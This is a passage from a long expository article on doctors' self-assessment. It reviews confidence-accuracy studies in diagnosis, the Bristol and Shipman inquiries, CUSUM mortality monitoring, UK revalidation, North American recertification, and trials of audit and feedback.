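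People also predict what they will remember more accurately if they wait after studying. Their predictions correlate 0.42 with later performance when made immediately and 0.75 when delayed, because by then the material no longer feels familiar just from having been read. The end of a course is therefore a bad time for a doctor to rate her knowledge.

These clues can also mislead. On some questions, the answer that most people find obvious is wrong, and those who feel surest are the least likely to be right. Fraundorf and colleagues see a similar danger in diagnosis. Because the right diagnosis often comes to a doctor quickly, she may not be suspicious enough of a wrong one that comes just as fast.

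### Confidence in a diagnosis

Friedman, Gatti and colleagues (2005), in *Do physicians know when their diagnoses are correct?*, tested this kind of judgement on difficult cases. They recruited 72 senior medical students, 72 senior residents and 72 faculty internists (specialists in adult medicine) at three American academic medical centres. Each participant read nine case summaries of two to four pages, listed possible diagnoses for each, and rated how likely they were to seek help. The researchers treated a wish for help as low confidence, and counted an answer as correct if the true diagnosis was anywhere on the list.

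Confidence matched correctness in 64% of the faculty's cases, 63% of the residents' and 78% of the students' (*You think the diagnosis is correct, but are you right about being right?*, Today's Hospitalist, 2005). The students' lead is misleading because they were right only about a quarter of the time, so they could have scored about 74% by asking for help with every case. Friedman told the magazine that the students knew they were out of their depth.

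The published figures are detailed enough to work out, approximately, how often each group would have sought help when wrong and when right.

| Group | Correct diagnoses | Would seek help when wrong | Would seek help when right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 26% | 93% | 63% |
| Residents | 44% | 73% | 50% |
| Faculty | 50% | 74% | 46% |

The faculty would have asked for help with about three-quarters of the cases they got wrong, but also with nearly half of those they got right. This corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. The residents' and students' figures are within 0.03 of that, so experience made these doctors better at diagnosis but hardly better at telling which of their diagnoses were wrong.

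In all three groups, most mismatches were cases in which someone was right but wanted help. Friedman considered this a risk too, because unneeded advice can lead a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis. He worried more about doctors who were wrong and saw no need for help, and he concluded that decision-support software should sometimes offer advice before a doctor asks for it.

Doctors' confidence seems to become a poorer guide to their accuracy as cases get harder. In an experiment published in 2013, 118 American general internists diagnosed four written cases, two easier and two harder. They received the information in stages, from the patient's history to the definitive test results, and rated their confidence from 0 to 10 at each stage. They were right 55.3% of the time on the easier cases and 5.8% on the harder ones, yet their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4. Read as percentages,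 those ratings were 17 points too high on the easier cases and 58 points too high on the harder ones, though a doctor who gives a rating of 6 may not mean a 60% chance. The more confident doctors were, the fewer extra tests they asked for.

Two cases are a small sample of difficult medicine, and a case that 94% of doctors get wrong is close to a trick question. Sorting cases by difficulty also creates the same problem as sorting students by score, because whenever confidence follows accuracy only loosely, doctors will look most overconfident on the cases that most of them get wrong. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that doctors are overconfident in general, and Friedman's participants, who also had hard cases, were more often underconfident. But a doctor whose confidence barely drops when she is probably wrong still puts her patient in danger, whatever the statistical cause.

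Newer studies found the same kind of gap, but smaller. In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* (2023), interns who read X-rays were right on 65% of easy cases and 40% of difficult ones, while their average confidence fell from 6.3 to 5.4. In *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students* (2025), average confidence stayed between 6.1 and 7.2 out of 10 across the seven cases it reports, although the share of participants who were right ranged from 35% to 70%. Participants were slightly more confident on the case that 35% got right than on one that 54% got right.

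Doctors who sense that a case is difficult may not be much more likely to seek help with it. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy among internal medicine residents* (2021), residents found the cases they got wrong more complex than those they got right and put more effort into them, and both differences were fairly large. Yet they wanted to consult another resource on 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, a difference that was not statistically significant.

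### Why confidence stays high on hard cases

Berner and Graber's review, *Overconfidence as a Cause of Diagnostic Error in Medicine* (2008), started from the fact that doctors make most diagnoses by fast, automatic thinking, and linked overconfidence to diagnostic errors. In *Diagnostic error, overconfidence and self-knowledge* (2017), the philosopher Quassim Cassam distinguishes three ways to understand such a claim. Overconfidence could be a fault in the doctor's character (a personal explanation), a product of mental shortcuts that she is unaware of (sub-personal), or a result of how the health system works (systemic).

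Missing feedback is a plausible systemic cause. Doctors who hear nothing more about a patient may carry on as if they had been right. Suppose a doctor is right on 90 out of 100 routine cases and 40 out of 100 hard ones, but hears about only one error in ten and assumes she was right about the rest. She will know of one routine mistake and six hard ones, so her success rates will seem to be 99% and 94%, a gap of five points instead of the real 50. Even if her confidence perfectly matched the results she knows about, it would hardly fall when a case is hard.

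Feedback probably explains only part of this. In the trial with interns, it improved the match between confidence and accuracy on easy X-rays but not on difficult ones. Knowledge may explain the rest. *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* (2019), a study in dermatology, suggests that doctors need the same knowledge to judge a diagnosis as to make it, much as Kruger and Dunning argued about grammar.

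Warning doctors about overconfidence is unlikely to fix this. Fraundorf and colleagues report that people who were told that a feeling of ease can mislead, and asked to disregard it, only partly succeeded. People also fail to use what they know about their own minds. They know that memories fade, but people who predict how much they will remember in a year give about the same answer as people who predict for next week. They take fading into account only when the question contains the word "forgetting". This is a particular problem for a doctor judging, years after her training, whether she is still up to date.

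The broadest recent review is *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare* (BMJ Quality and Safety, December 2025). Aiyer, Higham and Yeung found 77 studies in which clinicians or students reported their confidence in a diagnosis, and concluded that confidence and accuracy rarely match, whatever the clinician's experience. Some studies found overconfidence, especially on complex cases, and others found underconfidence, which was common among trainees.

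Clinicians' confidence seems to rise with years of experience and the amount of information they have, while their accuracy seems to depend more on medical knowledge and the quality of the information. In one study, clinicians became more confident when they received extra patient details with no diagnostic value. In another, an incorrect patient history led both novices and experienced clinicians to the wrong diagnosis, but their confidence stayed fairly high.

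The review's conclusion is harder to interpret than it looks, because only 33 of the 77 studies analysed whether confidence matched accuracy, and they used different measures. Thirteen subtracted accuracy from confidence, which tests calibration, and 11 compared confidence in right and wrong diagnoses, which tests resolution. Another 13 used correlations or regressions, some of them across clinicians, and a few studies used more than one measure. Aiyer and colleagues did not grade the quality of the studies. Most of the 77 used written cases, and their results may not carry over to the ward. In one study, nurses were both less accurate and less confident in a realistic simulation than on paper.

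The evidence for self-monitoring is still better than the evidence for overall self-ratings. People hesitate more over answers that turn out to be wrong, and the doctors in Friedman's study wanted help more often when they were wrong than when they were right. A doctor's doubts about a particular case are worth acting on, but her confidence is weak evidence that a hard case needs no second look. If Friedman's faculty had sent a colleague only the cases they had doubts about, the colleague would have seen about 60% of their cases but only three-quarters of their errors.

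## Inquiries, revalidation and recertification, from the 1990s to now

In Britain, scandals did more than this research to end medicine's trust in self-judgement. The General Medical Council (GMC), which registers British doctors and can strike them off, voted in 1999 to make them prove their competence periodically. Some studies had appeared by then, including Tracey's from Auckland, but Davis and colleagues did not publish their review until seven years after the vote. *Can GPs working in secure environments in England re-license* recounts that a series of medical scandals in the 1990s had led the government to demand a review of medical regulation. The two cases that most shaped what followed involved surgeons who misread their own results and a family doctor who murdered his patients.

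### Children's heart surgery in Bristol

A public inquiry led by the lawyer Ian Kennedy spent almost three years investigating complex heart surgery performed on children at the Bristol Royal Infirmary between 1984 and 1995. According to its *Final Report*, published in 2001, between 30 and 35 more children under the age of one died after open-heart surgery there from 1991 to 1995 than would have died in a typical English unit. The death rate for these children was probably double the national rate, and it had not been falling as it had in other centres.

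The surgeons and their colleagues kept logs of operations, as the BRI Inquiry's *Statistics Relating to the Clinical Performance of Paediatric Cardiac Surgical Services* describes, and produced annual summaries and reports for audit meetings. They also sent their results to a national register of heart surgery, which sent back national totals. By 1990 at the latest, they had data showing that they did worse than other centres.

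The clinicians found reasons to carry on. They expected their results to improve with practice, and hoped that a new surgeon and a move to a single site would solve the remaining problems. Some argued that their patients were sicker than other hospitals' patients, but the inquiry's statisticians tested and rejected that explanation. The clinicians also took comfort from better figures for 1990, but that year proved to be an exception.

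Nobody else stepped in for years, and the hospital did not formally stop the operations until 1995. Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist there, wrote to the chief executive in 1990 and then collected his own data. Colleagues told him to verify his numbers and discuss them with others, including the people whose work worried him. Professor Farndon, who reported to the hospital's audit committee, told the BRI Inquiry that he had relied on the national register to reveal any problem. The government's advisory group on specialist services thought that the health authorities or the Royal College of Surgeons were monitoring quality, while the college thought that the advisory group or the hospital was doing it.

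The inquiry admitted that some of its judgement depended on hindsight, and it blamed the organisation of the service more than any individual. The unit was short of nurses and heart specialists, but so were other units with better results. Bristol is an unusual case of poor self-assessment because the doctors already had an external standard. They reached the wrong conclusion because they interpreted that standard themselves, as Codman did when he decided which of his bad results were his own fault. The inquiry wrote that the clinicians "had no one to satisfy but themselves", and it recommended compulsory appraisal, continuing education and revalidation for all healthcare professionals.

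### Telling poor surgery from bad luck

A surgeon who loses two of ten patients may be doing badly or may have been unlucky. Statisticians have a way to decide when bad luck stops being a believable explanation, which is to keep a running score and update it after every operation. *Debate*, an article on monitoring surgical performance, sets out one version, the risk-adjusted cumulative sum or CUSUM. Let $p$ be the patient's chance of dying if care is acceptable, and let $R$ be the increase in the odds of death that the monitor is meant to detect. The score changes by

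$$\ln\frac{R}{1-p+Rp}\ \text{ after a death,}\qquad \ln\frac{1}{1-p+Rp}\ \text{ after a survival.}$$

Suppose a 10% death rate is acceptable and the hospital wants to detect a rate of 20%. The odds of death are 1 to 9 in the first case and 1 to 4 in the second, so $R$ is 2.25. Each death adds 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) to the score, because a death is twice as likely at the higher rate. Each survivor subtracts 0.118, because survival is only slightly less likely at the higher rate (80% against 90%). The score never goes below zero, so years of good results can't hide a surgeon's later decline. The monitor signals when the score reaches 4.6. At that point, the results since the score was last zero are about 100 times as likely at a 20% death rate as at 10%.

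Seven deaths in a row would trigger a signal, but a poor surgeon's record usually looks less dramatic. If the true death rate is 20%, the score rises by an average of

$$0.2 \times 0.693 - 0.8 \times 0.118 = 0.044$$

per operation, so it takes roughly 100 operations to reach 4.6. By then about 20 patients have died instead of ten. A surgeon whose true rate is 10% will also trigger a signal eventually, but on average only after more than 3,000 operations. A lower threshold would catch poor surgeons sooner and accuse more good ones.

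The formula also addresses the argument that some surgeons take sicker patients. With the same $R$, a death adds 0.79 if the patient's risk of dying was 2%, but only 0.33 if it was 50%. This adjustment is fair only if the risk estimates are right.

Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, applied a closely related method to old records. They found that it could have raised an alarm about Bristol once the national register's figures for 1991 came out, years before the operations stopped. They also tested it on deaths among the elderly patients of Harold Shipman, a family doctor in Greater Manchester who murdered around 250 people over some 20 years. The alarm would have come in 1985 or not until 1997, depending on the data source and the death rate used for comparison. The police arrested him in 1998.

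These results show what was possible with the records of the time, but the researchers knew where to look. A national monitor of family doctors would also raise alarms about innocent ones, such as those with many patients in nursing homes, and someone would have to investigate each alarm. England runs such a system for hospitals. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* traces this system to analyses that the Bristol inquiry commissioned in 1999. Since 2007 the system has used CUSUM charts to check deaths each month for 122 diagnoses and procedures. One of its early alerts helped trigger the first investigation of Stafford Hospital, where emergency care was failing badly.

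### The Shipman Inquiry and the GMC's first plan

By 2003 the GMC planned to revalidate doctors who completed five annual appraisals, provided the local health service had no outstanding concerns. Appraisal was mainly a private conversation with a colleague about the doctor's development, and a doctor could hardly fail it.

Dame Janet Smith, the judge who led the inquiry into Shipman's crimes, attacked this plan in her fifth report, published on 9 December 2004 (Health Professions Council, *Report on the 5th Report of the Shipman Inquiry*, 2005). She recommended that the GMC change its arrangements to include an evaluation of a doctor's fitness to practise, which was how the law defined revalidation. She also criticised the GMC's handling of complaints, noting that its administrative staff had closed 65% of those it received in 2003, and wanted to end the majority that elected doctors held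 on its council. The UK Government accepted her recommendation on revalidation in *Safeguarding Patients* (2007). The GMC had planned to start revalidation in April 2005, but it dropped that date and the scheme began in December 2012.

Smith objected that the GMC proposed to vouch for doctors whom nobody had evaluated, an argument that did not depend on research into self-assessment. Shipman is a poor example of a doctor who misjudges his own competence, since he killed people deliberately and hid it. His case gave politicians a reason to tighten revalidation, but appraisal of any kind would probably not have caught him. One psychiatrist later told researchers that Shipman would have ticked all the boxes.

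### Revalidation since 2012

Doctors need a licence to practise in the UK, and about every five years the GMC decides whether each doctor may keep it. Doctors collect evidence about their work and discuss it once a year with an appraiser. They must record their continuing education every year and discuss any significant events and complaints. At least once in each five-year cycle, they must also show work on improving quality, such as an audit, and collect feedback from patients and colleagues.

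The responsible officer, a senior doctor in the same organisation, considers each doctor's appraisals together with local records of complaints and incidents. The officer then recommends that the GMC revalidate the doctor or postpone the decision, or reports that the doctor has not taken part. None of these options is a finding that the doctor is not good enough. Serious concerns go through a separate disciplinary process.

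*Evaluating the regulatory impact of medical revalidation* (2018), which the GMC commissioned from the research group UMbRELLA, reports that the GMC had approved revalidation for 184,101 doctors by the end of November 2017. The GMC had also postponed 42,561 decisions because the evidence was incomplete, and withdrawn 3,840 licences because doctors had not taken part.

Doctors still choose much of the evidence. They pick their courses, gather the documents and write reflections on their learning. In UMbRELLA's 2015 survey, 36% had chosen their own appraiser, though local rules meant that the share was about 90% in Wales and 8% in Scotland. Feedback from colleagues is one of the more independent parts, but a doctor may have trouble finding enough people who know her work. One locum, who moves between practices to fill gaps, said that some colleagues had declined to comment, which left a skewed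 group of respondents. *Evaluating the development of medical revalidation in England and its impact* (Archer, Bloor and colleagues, 2018) found that some organisations had begun sending complaints and incident reports straight to the appraiser rather than relying on the doctor to bring them.

In the same UMbRELLA survey, 42% of doctors said they had changed something after their latest appraisal, most often what they studied. Of those who had changed nothing and gave a reason, 56% said they had found no need for change, which may have been right but was also a self-assessment.

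Two sources give evidence of how well the process finds doctors who are struggling. Appraisers told UMbRELLA that they had formally reported concerns about 1.7% of the doctors they saw in a year, and had noticed but not reported concerns about another 5.2%. They said the appraisal itself had resolved most of the unreported concerns. Archer and colleagues examined about 100 closed cases of concern about family doctors. Most had begun with a complaint from a patient, and appraisal had rarely brought a problem to light. Investigators following up a complaint quite often found further problems that nobody had complained about, so many similar problems may go unnoticed among doctors whose patients never complain. About half of the cases ended with a recommendation to discuss the matter at the doctor's next appraisal, but there was no system for checking that this happened.

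### Did patients benefit?

Archer and colleagues tested this with English hospital records from 2008 to 2015, looking mainly at deaths and readmissions for six conditions and operations, including heart attack, stroke and hip replacement. The GMC had given consultants (senior hospital specialists) different revalidation dates, so the researchers could look for a change after each consultant's own date. This made them less likely to mistake the effect of some other national event for an effect of revalidation. Death rates fell for all six, but revalidation did not alter the trend, even among consultants whose earlier results had been poor.

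The measures would have missed a modest benefit. With one exception, individual doctors and hospitals together accounted for no more than 11% of the variation in outcomes. The rest came from chance and from differences between patients that the records did not capture. Most consultants also treated too few patients with any one condition for their results to reliably reflect their skill, the same problem that makes a CUSUM slow. The study therefore cannot rule out that revalidation helped, but its data do not support claims of a large effect on deaths in hospital.

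The researchers did find that consultants waiting for their first recommendation stopped hospital work at 2.3 times the rate seen before the scheme. After a postponement or a report of not taking part, the rate was 3.5 times as high. Part of this comparison is between later and earlier years, so other reasons for leaving may explain some of the rise. There was no clear evidence that the scheme was driving out the least safe doctors. After allowing for the number of comparisons they had made, the researchers found no significant difference in patients' death rates between consultants who left and those who stayed.

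The Department of Health had justified the cost by forecasting that 3.7 million patients would each gain the equivalent of half a day in full health. Archer and colleagues could not confirm any of the forecast benefits, and concluded that nobody could yet show that revalidation was cost-effective. In UMbRELLA's survey, 37% of doctors said they spent longer preparing for appraisal than they used to, while 20% said they spent less time. The odds of a postponement were 1.69 times as high for Black doctors as for white doctors, after adjustment for age, place of training and other characteristics.

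The scheme may also have made doctors less candid. Doctors are supposed to admit mistakes in appraisal, but appraisal now feeds into a decision about their licence. In *The Evolving Purposes of Medical Revalidation in the United Kingdom*, one person interviewed in 2015 suspected that doctors were "sanitizing their reflections" to secure a favourable recommendation. *Using clinical supervision to improve the quality and safety of patient care* argues that doctors who must write reflections for someone else to assess are less likely to write about the uncertain cases that expose their weaknesses.

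These fears grew in 2018, when the High Court allowed the GMC to strike off Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee paediatrician convicted of manslaughter over the death of a six-year-old boy. Many doctors believed that prosecutors had used her written reflections against her, although the jury had not seen them. She later regained her place on the register. In a survey by Pulse, a magazine for family doctors, more than half of the respondents said they had changed their appraisal reflections or stopped writing them because of the case. Regulators who rely on self-criticism as evidence have a problem if doctors expect to be punished for it.

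Official verdicts have been more favourable. Sir Keith Pearson, who chaired the GMC's advisory board on revalidation, reviewed the scheme in 2016, drawing largely on feedback from people involved in running it. He thought it had already brought significant benefits, according to MDDUS's *Revalidation requirements need greater clarity* (2017). In the *GMC statement on the publication of evaluating the regulatory impact*, Una Lane, the GMC's director of registration, pointed out that most doctors now had regular appraisals. That is a real change, especially for groups whom employers used to neglect, but appraisal rates measure activity. New guidance in 2018 stressed the quality of the evidence over its quantity and set no minimum or maximum amount, according to MDDUS's *GMC updates revalidation guidance to address concerns* (2018).

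The GMC postponed many revalidations during the COVID-19 pandemic. When appraisals resumed, the health service in England asked for less paperwork and told appraisers to pay more attention to doctors' wellbeing. In 2026 revalidation still consists of annual appraisals and a recommendation roughly every five years.

### Practice visits and colleague ratings in Canada

Canadian regulators were checking doctors at work before either British scandal became public. From around 1980, the College of Physicians and Surgeons of Ontario sent trained doctors into colleagues' practices to read a sample of patients' records and then discuss them with the colleague. The college picked some practices at random and others because of the doctor's age. Quebec's regulator developed similar inspections. These visits give the doctor little control over what the assessor sees, although they share the weaknesses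 of any chart audit.

Alberta chose a cheaper method, multisource feedback. In 1999 its regulator began asking patients, medical colleagues and other co-workers to complete questionnaires about each doctor every five years. The comparison of 304 specialists' self-ratings with their colleagues' opinions came from this programme. In 2008 Violato, Lockyer and Fidler reported on 250 family doctors who had been assessed twice. Ratings from colleagues and co-workers had improved by a small to moderate amount, but without a comparison group, the researchers couldn't tell whether the feedback had caused the improvement.

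*Doctor performance assessment in daily practise* (2007), a review of 64 studies, found that peer assessment was the most feasible method in cost and time, and that hardly anyone had studied whether such assessments improved care. All but two of the systems it covered used a single method, so a doctor who was good with people but whose knowledge was out of date could do well in one system and badly in another.

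Both provinces have since asked doctors to do more of the assessment themselves. Most doctors in Ontario now go through a quality improvement programme in which they describe their practice, review some of their own charts and write a plan. Alberta asks doctors to complete improvement projects over a five-year cycle, using data about their practice. These programmes are easier to run for a whole profession, and doctors may learn more from a project they care about. But a doctor who reviews her own charts may miss the same things she missed when she treated the patients.

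### Maintenance of certification in the United States

States license American doctors, and private specialty boards certify them as specialists. Certification is legally voluntary, but many hospitals and insurers require it. Certificates used to last for life. The family medicine board issued time-limited certificates from its founding in 1969, and the internal medicine board began issuing ten-year certificates in 1990. Doctors who already had lifetime certificates kept them. No single scandal prompted these changes, which came long before the 2006 review. The boards argued mainly that medical knowledge changes, so a test passed at 30 proves little about a doctor at 60.

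In 2000 the boards agreed on a common programme called maintenance of certification. Besides lifelong learning and self-assessment, it required good professional standing, an examination and evidence of performance in practice.

Doctors revolted after the internal medicine board tightened its rules in 2014. They now had to complete activities every few years, and the board published on its website whether they were taking part. Paul Teirstein, a cardiologist in California, started a petition against the new rules that gathered about 20,000 signatures. Critics called the activities busywork, objected to the fees and said that nobody had shown they helped patients. In February 2015 the board's president, Richard Baron, apologised and suspended several requirements, including the one on performance in practice, but the board kept the examination. Teirstein and others founded a rival board that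 renews certificates without an examination, based on continuing education that doctors choose.

The evidence on patient care is mixed, and the results depend heavily on which doctors the researchers compared. The switch to ten-year certificates created a natural experiment because internists certified just before 1990 never had to recertify, while those certified just after did. In 2014 Gray and colleagues compared the two groups' patients in Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans. They found no difference in hospital admissions that good outpatient care might have prevented, though costs grew slightly more slowly for patients whose doctors had to recertify. The same year, Hayes and colleagues compared 105 internists at veterans' hospitals on ten measures of care and found no significant differences between those with lifetime and time-limited certificates.

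In 2018, Gray and colleagues found a more favourable result among internists who had all received time-limited certificates. Those who had kept their certificates current did better on five of six measures, such as giving patients with diabetes the recommended tests. But these doctors chose whether to recertify, and a conscientious doctor may be more likely both to sit the examination and to order the tests. The 2014 comparisons avoid most of that problem because the date of certification determined who faced the requirement. They are better evidence of the rule's effect, and they offer little support for it. The 2018 study does suggest that a hospital can learn something about a doctor from a lapsed certificate, whatever the cause of the difference in care.

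Sandhu, Dudley and Kazi estimated in 2015 that the programme would cost the average internist $23,607 over ten years, mostly in the value of their time. Partly in response to such complaints, the boards have moved from one large examination to smaller sets of questions at regular intervals. The anaesthetists' board was the first to move, dropping its ten-year examination in 2016. Since 2022, internists have been able to answer up to 30 questions a quarter for five years, with four minutes for each and permission to look things up. Most of the other boards now offer something similar.

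An open-book question is closer to ordinary practice than a closed-book examination, but it doesn't test whether a doctor would notice, while seeing a patient, that she needed to look something up. The anaesthetists' board comes closer to testing this by asking doctors how confident they are in each answer before revealing the right one.

The new format has not ended the dispute. A second petition against the internal medicine board's programme drew a similar number of signatures in 2023, and the main cardiology societies applied to set up their own certifying board. The boards' umbrella organisation turned them down in 2025.

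## Audit and feedback, from the 1980s to now

Asking doctors is the cheapest way to find out how they treat patients between examinations. In *Evidence of self-report bias in assessing adherence to guidelines*, Adams, Soumerai and colleagues (1999) examined how reliable the answers are. They collected 326 studies from 1980 to 1996 on whether clinicians followed guidelines. By 1995, 41% of such studies relied on self-reports alone. Ten of the studies also had comparable figures from an objective source, such as patients' records, prescriptions or actors who visited as patients. In 87% of the 37 comparisons these allowed, clinicians reported following the guideline more often than they did. The median overestimate was 27 percentage points, so clinicians who said they offered a test to 80% of eligible patients would typically have offered it to about 53%.

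Some of these clinicians probably knew they followed guidelines less often than they reported. When researchers asked why they had not followed them, they mentioned fear of lawsuits, missing equipment and financial incentives. Adams and colleagues suspect that many had given the answer they thought they ought to give. In two of the five comparisons without an overestimate, the doctors apparently didn't know the guideline, so they had no approved answer to give. If that explanation is right, teaching doctors a guideline could raise the adherence they report without changing how they treat anyone. Incomplete records also exaggerate the gap between reported and measured adherence.

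### The audit cycle

Audit and feedback means measuring practice against set criteria and reporting the result to the practitioner. Ivers and Foy (2025) recount in *Audit, Feedback, and Behaviour Change* that many countries have made audit part of how they run health services since the 1980s, though Britain did so systematically only after Bristol and other scandals. Audit is mainly for helping ordinary doctors do better, whereas hospitals use CUSUM charts to catch dangerous results early.

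A group practice that wants its doctors to prescribe fewer unnecessary antibiotics would first choose criteria for an audit, for example that a child with a cold should not get an antibiotic. Paul Lembcke, an American epidemiologist who published an influential audit of pelvic surgery in 1956, wanted criteria to be objective, verifiable and relevant to patients' outcomes, among other things. But audits can only cover what someone can measure, and doctors may think that other parts of their work matter more.

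The practice then picks the cases. Doctors who choose their own charts may favour patients they treated by the book, perhaps without realising it. *Comparing Resident Self-Report to Chart Audits for Quality Improvement Projects* raises this risk about residents. A random sample avoids it. Computerised records make it easy to include every patient, but they often lack the detail needed to judge a decision. For example, a child whose visit was coded as a cold may also have had an ear infection, which a reviewer would discover only by reading the notes.

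A doctor who learns that she prescribes antibiotics for 40% of colds can't tell whether that is high without a target or her colleagues' figures for comparison. The group's average is a poor target, because about half the doctors will learn that they do at least as well as their peers, even if the whole practice prescribes far too much. The comparison can also be unfair to a doctor with sicker patients.

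The practice then reports the results to the doctors. This step fails if the figures are a year old, go to someone who can't act on them, or cover dozens of indicators at once. The doctors should then agree on a change, but many audits never get that far. Ivers and Foy say established programmes sometimes work hard on the accuracy of their data and neglect the rest of the cycle. An analysis of Britain's national audits found that the audits could target their feedback better and improve their recommendations. Finally, the practice measures again. Otherwise, nobody will know whether anything improved, and a busy doctor can easily ignore a single report.

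### What the trials found

Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, has reviewed the randomised trials of audit and feedback several times. *Audit and feedback* (Ivers, Jamtvedt and colleagues, 2012) included 140 trials. The median increase in how often clinicians did what was recommended was 4.3 percentage points, and the middle half of the results ranged from 0.5 to 16 points.

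Cochrane published the current version of its review, *Audit and feedback*, in 2025 and reissued it in 2026 with the same figures. It covers 292 trials found in searches up to June 2020. In the 177 trials that compared feedback with no feedback and reported suitable data, the median gain was 2.7 percentage points, and the middle half of the results ran from 0.0 to 8.6. The mean, which gives larger trials more weight, was 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2). If doctors were giving the right treatment to 60 patients in 100, a programme with the mean effect would raise that to about 66.

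The two medians are not comparable, because the 2012 figure excludes trials with a high risk of bias and gives more weight to trials with more health professionals. The lower median therefore does not show that feedback has become less effective. Ivers and Foy report that effects have grown slightly over the past decade.

An average effect is also a poor guide to what the next programme will achieve. *Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care* pooled six studies that used feedback to reduce care of little value to patients. On average, feedback cut the odds of such care by 18%, but the prediction interval, which estimates the range of effects in new settings, ran from a 52% cut to a 40% increase.

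There is less evidence that audit and feedback makes patients healthier. The 2012 review included only six studies with yes-or-no patient outcomes, and their median effect was close to zero. A French trial of 40 surgical departments had a better result. Some departments carried on as usual, while others received quarterly charts of their own results and had trained colleagues lead discussions of them. The risk of a major adverse event after digestive surgery fell by 0.9 percentage points in the departments with charts, compared with the others.

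The current Cochrane review also found larger effects when feedback gave clinicians their own data instead of their team's, and when it compared them with top performers or a benchmark. Comparing them with the average of all peers made no significant difference. Effects were larger when a respected colleague was involved, when clinicians could discuss the results, and when they received help and a plan for improving. Clinicians whose performance was low at the start improved more.

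Most of these findings are uncertain because they come from comparing different trials, and other differences between the programmes could explain them. For example, in the 2012 review, feedback seemed to work better when clinicians received it more than once, as theory predicts, but the current review found the opposite. This may be because organisers keep sending reports when a problem is hard to fix.

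Trials that directly compare two kinds of feedback are more trustworthy. They support showing clinicians how they compare with peers and designing reports so the most important problems are easy to find and act on. Such trials came late because researchers kept testing feedback against no feedback long after they had an answer. A later analysis of the trials in the 2012 review found that the average effect had stabilized by 2003, after 30 trials.

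### Why some programmes achieve much more

Ivers and colleagues explained in 2012 why feedback might work. Doctors want to give good care but are poor at assessing themselves, so they don't know when they are falling short. On this account, feedback should help only doctors who are falling short, don't know it and can fix it.

This could make the average gain small even if some doctors improve a lot. Suppose that 50 doctors out of 100 have a real shortfall, half of those accept the data, and half of those who accept it can act on it. If each of the remaining 12 or so doctors improves by 30 points, the average gain for the whole group is still less than four points.

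One of the largest gains came from a trial in 25 primary care hospitals in rural China, where doctors gave antibiotics to most children with upper respiratory infections. Some of the hospitals began reviewing each doctor's prescribing at monthly meetings and asked those in the top 10% to explain why they had not followed the guidelines. Within six months, prescribing fell from 82% to 40% in these hospitals and from 75% to 70% in the others. After adjustment for other differences, the programme had reduced prescribing by 29 percentage points. The high starting rate left plenty of room for improvement, and a doctor can decide on the spot not to prescribe. However, the reduction can't all be credited to feedback, because the programme also trained doctors and educated the children's caregivers.

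A trial in 144 general practices in West Yorkshire, England, showed that the effect of feedback depends on how much control doctors have over the result. Practices received quarterly reports that ranked them against others, along with educational visits and computerised support. High-risk prescribing fell from 7.2% to 5.2%, but the same approach had no effect on diabetes control, which also depends on what patients do.

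Small gains can still be worthwhile if the programme is cheap and reaches many patients. When a version of the West Yorkshire reports went to 316 practices to reduce opioid prescribing, about 15,000 fewer patients received the drugs. But governments do not always continue such programmes. *Rebuilding A&F in general practice* (2026), from the Melbourne primary care organisation EMPHN, describes how Australia wound down its national feedback programmes for general practitioners.

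### Feedback that conflicts with a doctor's self-image

According to Ivers and Foy, doctors who receive disappointing figures tend to say that their patients are different, that the data are inadequate, or that they don't know how to do better. The first two responses let a doctor dismiss the result without changing anything. A doctor who has long thought of herself as careful may find it easier to doubt the data than herself. The psychologists Kluger and DeNisi warned in 1996 that feedback can do harm when people take it as a judgment of themselves rather than of how they did a task.

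This is a particular problem for the doctors who most need feedback. Self-ratings are only loosely related to performance, so doctors with the worst results will usually be the most surprised by them and have the most reason to suspect a mistake.

Doctors are sometimes right to be suspicious of audit results. Routine data often miss differences between patients, and an audit may treat a justified exception as an error. But the Bristol clinicians were wrong to attribute their poor results to sicker patients, so such objections should be checked, ideally by someone other than the doctor who raised them.

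In facilitated feedback, a colleague or trained facilitator goes through the results with the doctor. Together they can look up individual patients to see whether the data are correct, compare the doctor with others who treat similar patients, and work out what to change. Ivers and Foy recommend that someone the doctor trusts give the feedback, mention strengths as well as weaknesses, and focus on what the doctor could do better in future.

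In a trial, eight rural Kenyan hospitals received written feedback, guidelines and training on the care of sick children. Some also had face-to-face feedback, supervision and a local facilitator who helped staff solve problems. After 18 months, these hospitals gave the correct first dose of quinine, a malaria drug, in 92% of cases, compared with 67% in the others. They gave adequate fluids for severe dehydration in 67% of cases, compared with 41%. The trial can't show how much the facilitator contributed, because it included so few hospitals and the two programmes differed in so many ways. Facilitation also takes staff time, and most feedback programmes don't include it.

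### Watching oneself on video

Pattni, Scaffidi and colleagues (2023), in *Video-based interventions to improve self-assessment accuracy among physicians*, found nine studies that tested whether watching videos made doctors better at judging their own performance. Self-assessment improved in five of them, and the type of video seemed to matter. Watching their own performance helped participants in only two of the eight studies that tried it, while watching other people's performances, usually an expert's, helped in three of four.

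In one trial, 51 people who were new to endoscopy (examining the gut with a camera on a flexible tube) performed a simulated procedure and rated themselves. One group then watched their own recording, another watched an expert, and a third watched both. Self-assessments improved in the two groups that watched an expert, but not in the group that watched only themselves. This fits Kruger and Dunning's argument, since novices can't learn what good work looks like from a recording of their own performance.

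In a study of 26 senior surgical trainees who operated on anaesthetised pigs, watching recordings of their own operations brought their self-ratings closer to the assessors' ratings. Watching a video of an expert afterwards added nothing, perhaps because the trainees already knew what a good operation looks like. But they always watched their own recording first, which left less for the expert video to improve.

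The evidence is limited. The nine studies had 240 participants in total, only six of whom were fully trained doctors. Six studies had no separate comparison group, so practice at rating oneself could explain some of the improvement. Most also measured self-assessment straight after the video, and the review does not establish whether better self-assessment leads to better skills.

### Autopsy as an audit of diagnosis

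Most audits check whether doctors gave the right treatment for the diagnosis they made. An autopsy can show whether the diagnosis was right. Pathologists classify a missed main disease or cause of death as a major error, and as a class I error if the correct diagnosis might have changed the outcome.

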